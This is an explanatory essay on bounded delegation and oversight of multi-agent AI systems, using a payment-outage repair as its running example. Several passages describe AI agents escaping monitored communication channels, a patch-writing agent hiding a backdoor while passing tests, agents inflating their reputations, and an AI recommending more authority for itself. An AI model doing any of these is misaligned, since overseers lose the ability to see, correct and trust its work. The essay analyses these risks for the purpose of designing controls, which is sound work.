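To withdraw several grants at once, the software must remove all of them from the graph before making the second list. If the engineer withdraws only the payment grant or only the website grant, the tester is still authorized through the other. Software that examines the two withdrawals separately therefore finds that neither affects the tester, and leaves it running with no valid grant. Liu and colleagues found that combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of the random-graph cases they sampled.

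Another test of VERA used 500 recorded runs of agent workflows. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another source of authority, VERA preserved the agent, whereas a method that stops everything below the withdrawn grant revoked it. The runs repeat 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, so they confirm that the software follows its rule but can't show how common shared agents are.

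The rule works only when one valid grant is enough. If the shop requires both coordinators to approve a tester, withdrawing either grant should stop the tester. The rule is also wrong for an agent that an attacker controls. The shop should revoke that agent itself, no matter how many teams have authorised it.

### Agents whose parent has ended

An agent is orphaned if it keeps running after its parent has ended. Suppose the coordinator crashes at 02:46, two minutes after creating the deployer. Nobody has withdrawn any authority, so the deployer's credential still works. But no agent is waiting for its report or would notice if it failed.

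The shop could issue credentials that expire unless the harness regularly renews them. The harness would renew the deployer's credential every minute as long as the deployer's parent or a named person remained responsible for it. After a crash, renewals would stop and the credential would expire. This would limit how long an orphaned agent could act, but the harness would still have to stop its process.

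Stopping is a sensible default for a log reader or a tester, since a new one can repeat the work. It is riskier for a deployer in the middle of a release, which could leave half the servers on each version, with nothing watching the error rate. The gate could instead reassign the deployer to the engineer for the rest of its ten minutes. The new parent would need to:

- hold at least the authority that the deployer has;
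- receive its task, its results so far and any unfinished actions;
- take over its existing budget, without adding to it.

The gate should record the deployer's new parent and keep the original on record, because an investigator may need both. If the coordinator ended because someone revoked its authority, reassigning the deployer isn't enough. The deployer's authority came from the coordinator, so the engineer would have to issue a new grant or let the deployer stop.

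### More actions than a person can read

If five agents each act every five seconds, they take 60 actions a minute. A person who needs 20 seconds to understand each action can review only three a minute, so after ten minutes 570 actions are unreviewed. Among the failures of multi-agent systems, Reid and colleagues list oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

Reading a random selection of actions helps only with problems that recur. A person who reads 5 percent of actions has a 5 percent chance of seeing a single bad release. If the agents make the same kind of mistake 50 times, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent. Before a rare but serious action, the system has to wait for a person to approve it. The repair policy therefore requires the engineer's approval for a deployer, which prolongs the outage if the engineer is slow to answer.

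The system should use fixed rules for decisions that can't wait, such as rolling back a release when the error rate doubles, and notify the engineer afterwards. A model could also read all the actions and select some for review, but results on Who&When suggest it would miss many important steps. METR and Redwood had similar trouble when they relied on AI agents to analyse the message board at OpenAI. The engineer should therefore be able to pause the whole system without first working out what went wrong.

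### Who can inspect, revoke and stop

So far, the shop has owned every agent and every server. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum level of governance that the interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. In open environments, agents run on public infrastructure with no central authority. An organisation's own controls reach less far in each successive tier.

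For the shop, the difference might look like this:

| Tier | Inspect | Revoke | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The shop can read all records | The shop can withdraw any grant | The shop can end any process |
| Several under agreed rules | Each organisation can read its own records and whatever the rules oblige others to share | Each can withdraw its own grants, but the others must apply the withdrawal to their agents | Each can stop only its own agents, unless the rules give a shared platform that power |
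| Open environment | The shop can read only its side of the exchange | The shop can cancel access to its own systems | The other agent's operator can stop it, and perhaps its hosting or model provider |

If the tester passes work to the outside testing company under a contract and the shop then withdraws the tester's grant, the withdrawal may not reach the company's agents. In Liu and colleagues' recorded runs, revoking authority only within one organisation was incomplete in all 880 cases where the affected agents belonged to more than one. The contract should therefore require the company to keep lineage records, accept withdrawal notices within a set time and confirm that its agents have stopped. VERA's signed grants would let the shop check which agents should have lost their authority, but the company would still have to stop them.

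An open environment may have no such contract. Suppose the web researcher asks an unknown agent on the internet to explain the error code. The shop can stop the web researcher and block further messages, but it can't find out what the other agent did with the code or whether that agent created more agents. It may not know who operates the other agent. The shop's best protection is to decide what the web researcher may send before the web researcher contacts an outside agent.

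## The case for and against bounded delegation

Every limit in the repair system has a drawback. Waiting for the engineer prolongs the outage, and a rule against publishing after anyone has read the logs can block a harmless notice. Supporters of bounded delegation accept these drawbacks. Opponents argue that agents do better work if they decide for themselves which agents to create and what authority to pass on.

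### What limits make possible

The first benefit is containment. An attacker who takes over the log reader gets one night's logs, but one who takes over a single agent that does the whole repair could also release code.

Hyland and colleagues add that a designer can divide the components of harm among different agents or people. They name four ways to do this, and the repair includes an example of each.

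| Separation | In the repair |
|---|---|
| Knowledge from authority | The patch writer understands the flaw but can't touch production |
| Planning from execution | The coordinator plans a release, and the deployer carries it out |
| Access from communication | The log reader sees customers' details but has no network access |
| Proposal from approval | The coordinator requests a deployer, and the engineer agrees or refuses |

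A harmful release then requires more than one failure. If the patch writer produces a dangerous patch in 1 percent of repairs and the engineer misses 10 percent of those, one repair in every 1,000 will release a dangerous patch. If the engineer approves everything, the approval step adds no protection.

The idea of bounded delegation predates today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected AI to develop as a growing range of services that perform tasks for people, including building new services, and objected to the common picture of advanced AI as one mind that pursues its own goals. Together these services could provide superintelligent abilities, with agents as just one kind of product. In one of his examples, broad knowledge of the world can improve a translation system without widening its task.

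Hyland and colleagues keep this modular design but build it from agents, which can plan and respond to incentives. Unlike a translation service, which waits for text, an agent that writes patches may decide to create another agent to test them. Reviewing each component before release is therefore not enough, and the limits have to apply while the agents work.

Narrow tasks are also easier to check. Nobody can test a general model on everything it might do, but a tester agent only receives a branch and reports which tests passed. The shop can give it 200 branches with known faults and count how many it reports correctly. Hyland and colleagues suggest something similar for solutions that a more general agent discovers. Once a capable model has worked out how to renew a certificate, the shop can turn the method into a narrow agent and measure its success rate, cost and typical failures over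 many uses.

A contract also helps assign responsibility. A tester that reports a pass when a test failed has broken its contract. But the patch writer that corrected the wrong release followed its instructions, and automatic methods still fail to identify the decisive step in many such failures. Software also can't pay compensation. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each party be responsible for everything it passes on. If a subcontractor of the outside testing company loses the source code, the shop claims compensation from the testing company, which then claims it from the subcontractor.

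Hyland and colleagues argue largely by analogy, pointing to firms, markets and living organisms as capable systems made of limited parts. They accept that bounded systems offer less general capability for the same compute and don't claim that such systems are always better.

### What fixed limits prevent

A designer who fixes roles in advance has to predict what the work will need, and that prediction can easily be wrong, as it was with the expired certificate. Tomašev and colleagues draw on contingency theory, which comes from research on organisations and holds that no single structure suits every situation. A rigid hierarchy can handle stable work, but a team doing uncertain work must be able to reorganise as it goes.

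Tomašev and colleagues also doubt that central registers of agents will scale. They propose markets in which one agent advertises a task and others bid for it, perhaps after negotiating the terms in ordinary language, so nobody designs the resulting team. If the winner fails to deliver, the task returns to auction, and the winner may have to pay any difference in price. But they also require contracts and restricted permissions, so they support giving agents more freedom in how they organise than in what they are allowed to do.

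Some work is hard to divide among specialist agents. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of open-ended research, complex strategy and problems that span several fields, and that narrow specialists can fail when conditions change. They would deliberately use more general agents for such work. This is sensible, but it means that some of the hardest work goes to agents whose abilities have not been narrowed.

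Fixed roles can also waste a capable model's abilities. Suppose the patch writer finds that the fault lies in a production setting it could correct with one line. It has to stop and report, and another agent then has to gather the context the patch writer already has.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues against confining AI to the role of a tool, a stricter limit than bounded delegation. He quotes Holden Karnofsky's description of a tool, which calculates the best action and shows it to a person, as a navigation app displays a route. An agent carries the action out. Branwen expects agents to surpass tools in both economic value and intelligence.

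His shortest argument compares their options. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it has every option that a tool has, and more. If A is the agent's set of options and T the tool's, then

best result in A ≥ best result in T.

Branwen notes that the agent needs to have learned when acting doesn't help. The worst result in A is also at least as bad as the worst in T, so a limit that removes catastrophic options may be worthwhile even if it removes some of the best ones too.

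Branwen bases the claim about intelligence on how machine-learning systems improve. A system can learn faster if it chooses which examples to study, how long to compute and what to try next. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from human games. It then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

However, those games had no effect outside the computer, and choosing training examples doesn't require authority over production servers. These examples support giving a patch writer great freedom inside a sandbox, as Wang also recommends, but they are much weaker support for letting it release its own patch.

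### Slow approvals and competition

Branwen's economic argument applies more directly to bounded agents, because many of them need a person's approval. If people take up a share h of the total time and everything else becomes k times faster, Amdahl's law gives

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

Suppose a repair takes 30 minutes, including three minutes of waiting for the engineer. If the agents become ten times faster, the repair takes 5.7 minutes, and waiting accounts for more than half of that. However fast the agents become, the repair can't take less than three minutes.

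People may also stop adding anything useful. Branwen describes advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used programs to catch blunders. Later, players chose among moves that the programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks in the wrong place, increasingly decided games. Branwen also sees signs that pressure to keep up is turning the human overseers of US military drones into rubber stamps.

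These examples are good reasons not to rely on a person to catch every bad action, but weaker reasons to remove limits enforced by software, which can check an action in well under a millisecond. Branwen cites the trading firm Knight Capital, whose losses mounted before its staff could correct the fault. Requiring a person to approve each trade would have made the business impractical, but an automatic cap on losses could have worked as fast as the trading software.

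Competition may still favour companies that grant agents wider authority. Branwen expects regulation and fear of disasters to slow the adoption of agents without removing the pressure to use them. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise argues that AI companies build agents because agents make business sense and users want them. Drexler, by contrast, argued that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Current coding products partly support both views. They act on their own, as Branwen expected, but people still choose their goals and can restrict their tools.

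### Four objections to bounded delegation

The coordinator plans the work and receives every report, so a design meant to spread power may concentrate it in the coordinator. Hyland and colleagues would narrow the coordinator's mandate, make the rules for assigning work transparent, and have several independent coordinators check one another. This answers the objection as far as authority is concerned, because the gate restricts which agents the coordinator can create, and the coordinator never has to hold the right to release if the engineer grants it directly to the deployer.

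The reply works less well for a coordinator's influence over other agents, because they rarely correct its mistakes. A coordinator that tells the patch writer to fix the wrong release can ruin the repair without any special permission. Additional coordinators could outvote a mistaken one, but three copies of the same model may well make the same mistake.

The gate also gives some power to whoever controls its policy. People can read that policy, unlike a model's reasoning, but anyone who can change it can remove many limits at once. The shop should therefore require two people to approve each change.

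Another objection is that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Hyland and colleagues picture a system's abilities on a chart with one axis for each, such as planning or coding. The agents together need enough of each ability for the task but should stay below the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. The researchers concede that several abilities may be dangerous in combination even if none reaches its dangerous level.

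Tomašev and colleagues add that an attacker can divide a forbidden job into harmless-looking tasks. One agent might find out who approves refunds, another might draft a message in the finance chief's style, and a third might send it. The purpose becomes clear only when someone looks at the three tasks together.

Hyland and colleagues reply that people can read messages between agents much more easily than the internal workings of a large model. This is an advantage over a single model if all messages use channels people can monitor. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 found another channel, so the reply shows that bounded systems can be easier to govern, but not that they are safe. The objection doesn't favour open-ended delegation either, since unrestricted agents can form even more combinations, and nobody has reviewed them in advance.

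Another difficulty is that designers often can't separate a useful ability, such as finding a flaw in payment code, from a dangerous one, such as exploiting it. Hyland and colleagues would let the agent keep its knowledge but withhold the authority to use it. This works in the payment-code repair because exploiting the flaw requires access to production.

Bounded delegation doesn't work when the answer itself is dangerous. If an agent explains to someone how to build a weapon, that person can act on the explanation without any permission from the system. Similarly, an agent needs only permission to write a message to persuade someone. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that limits don't completely solve this problem, and they call for monitoring, outside verification and human oversight in high-risk fields.

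Limits also can't prevent a harmful choice within an agent's scope. A patch writer could edit the right files, pass every test and still leave a backdoor into the payment service. Tomašev and colleagues list such backdoors among the threats from malicious agents and note that the backdoors go undetected because the task succeeds.

Hyland and colleagues suggest that narrow agents may be less likely to scheme because their abilities are limited. That could apply to a weak model, but restricting a strong model's permissions doesn't make it weaker. They also cite evidence that training a model on a narrow task can cause harmful behaviour on other tasks. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests, but this safeguard is unreliable when the agent itself is making the harmful choice.

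Neither reply succeeds. Limits reduce the damage from a bad choice within scope but don't make that choice less likely. The shop needs a more trustworthy model to make bad choices less likely, and independent review to catch the bad patches that remain.

### Authority that varies with the task and the record

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose an intermediate position. An agent's authority would depend on how serious a failure could be, whether anyone could undo it, and how well the agent has performed before. The process works roughly like this:

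1. The delegating agent divides the task until it can check the result of each part. If a result would be too subjective or too expensive to check, the agent divides that part again.
2. It looks up each candidate's reputation, a public record of past work, and compares it with the trust this task requires. An agent with a good reputation may still fall short of the level needed for a payment release.
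3. For routine, reversible work, the chosen agent can have a standing permission. For high-stakes work, it gets permission only when needed and only for that task, where appropriate after approval by a person or a third party.
4. Software monitors the work. If the agent's reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious, the software cancels its active tokens throughout the chain of delegation.
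5. If a reversible task fails, the delegating agent may reassign it automatically. If an irreversible and critical task fails, the delegating agent must end it or bring in a person.
6. After checking a successful result, the delegating agent signs a statement that becomes part of the other agent's record.

Very simple tasks can skip the process, because the effort of checking might outweigh the value of the work. Some checks, such as those on financial transactions or health data, are mandatory whatever an agent's reputation. Long delegation chains also have liability firebreaks, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top to renew its authority.

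The repair system could vary authority in a similar way.

| Action | Worst likely result | New agent | Agent with a long, relevant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests | Someone has to repeat them | Standing permission | Standing permission |
| Release to 1 percent of customers | Some payments fail until the rollback | The engineer approves each release | One release per incident, with automatic rollback |
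| Release to all customers | The shop loses sales | The engineer approves each release | The engineer approves each release |
| Delete customer records | Permanent loss | Refused | The data's owner approves each deletion |

This arrangement partly addresses the complaint about slow approvals, because people spend their time on the actions that matter most. Tomašev and colleagues want approval screens to require more thought as uncertainty rises, for example by having the approver write down a reason.

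But the proposal assumes that the delegating agent can check results, and dividing a task doesn't always make this possible. A research strategy, for example, may be impossible to judge until the research is finished, however finely the agent divides the work. The process is therefore least suitable for the work that is hardest to assign to fixed roles.

An agent's record must also be relevant to the new task. Suppose an agent completes 980 easy tasks but only 10 of 20 hard ones. Its overall success rate is 99 percent, but its rate on hard tasks is 50 percent. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that agents could inflate their reputations by accepting only easy work, and suggest separate credentials for particular skills. They also list attacks in which a competitor reports false failures or one operator creates many identities to manipulate the ratings.

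Identity is also a problem because operators can copy an agent, retrain it or relaunch it under a new name. Hyland and colleagues treat reputation under these conditions as an open question. An organization that owns all its agents avoids much of this problem because it can link each record to a model version, a prompt and a set of tools, and start a new record when any of them changes. It doesn't need a market, but it can still adjust an agent's authority according to the stakes. The benefits of the framework that Tomašev and colleagues propose remain to be tested.

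### Widening an agent's authority

Suppose the shop is considering letting the deployer make small releases without approval. An approval takes three minutes, and the outage costs €200 a minute, so skipping the approval saves €600. If a bad release costs €50,000, the change saves money only if it causes fewer than 1.2 additional bad releases per 100. To support this with 95 percent confidence from past requests alone, the shop would need about 250 comparable requests, none of them faulty.

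A clean record may also mean that the engineer has stopped checking. The shop can test for this by occasionally submitting a faulty request that the gate won't carry out even if it is approved. If the engineer approves it, the approval step offers little protection, and the shop can't use the record to judge whether the deployer is reliable. The shop should then find out why the engineer missed the fault, and perhaps add an automatic check, before it widens any permissions.

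The first extension should be small and temporary, such as permission to release to 1 percent of customers for one month. If a release fails or the model changes, software can withdraw the extension immediately, but restoring it should require a new decision.

The agent that would receive the authority shouldn't decide whether to grant it. The short essay *Tools want to become agents* argues that an AI asked for the best plan will tend to recommend using itself, because it is one of the most effective resources available. A coordinator asked how to shorten outages might therefore recommend more authority for coordinators, and someone else has to judge whether that recommendation is correct.

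The engineer on call is also a poor choice, at least during an incident. Tomašev and colleagues warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which a person has little real control over a system but takes the blame for its failures. Whoever is responsible for the payment service should decide during working hours, with time to study the records. If the change affects customers' data, the person responsible for that data should have to agree too. The team that runs the agents can supply evidence but shouldn't decide alone, because it benefits from faster releases.

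Even a careful owner may grant too much authority if competitors gain customers by skipping checks. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want governing bodies to require certain checks across a whole market. Such a rule protects careful companies only if somebody enforces it against their competitors.

Giving agents wider authority can also erode the skills of the people who oversee them. An engineer who no longer handles routine releases may not know what to do when an unusual one fails. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that agents would otherwise do, to preserve those skills. The shop could have an engineer carry out one routine release in twenty by hand, during the day, when a slower release does little harm.
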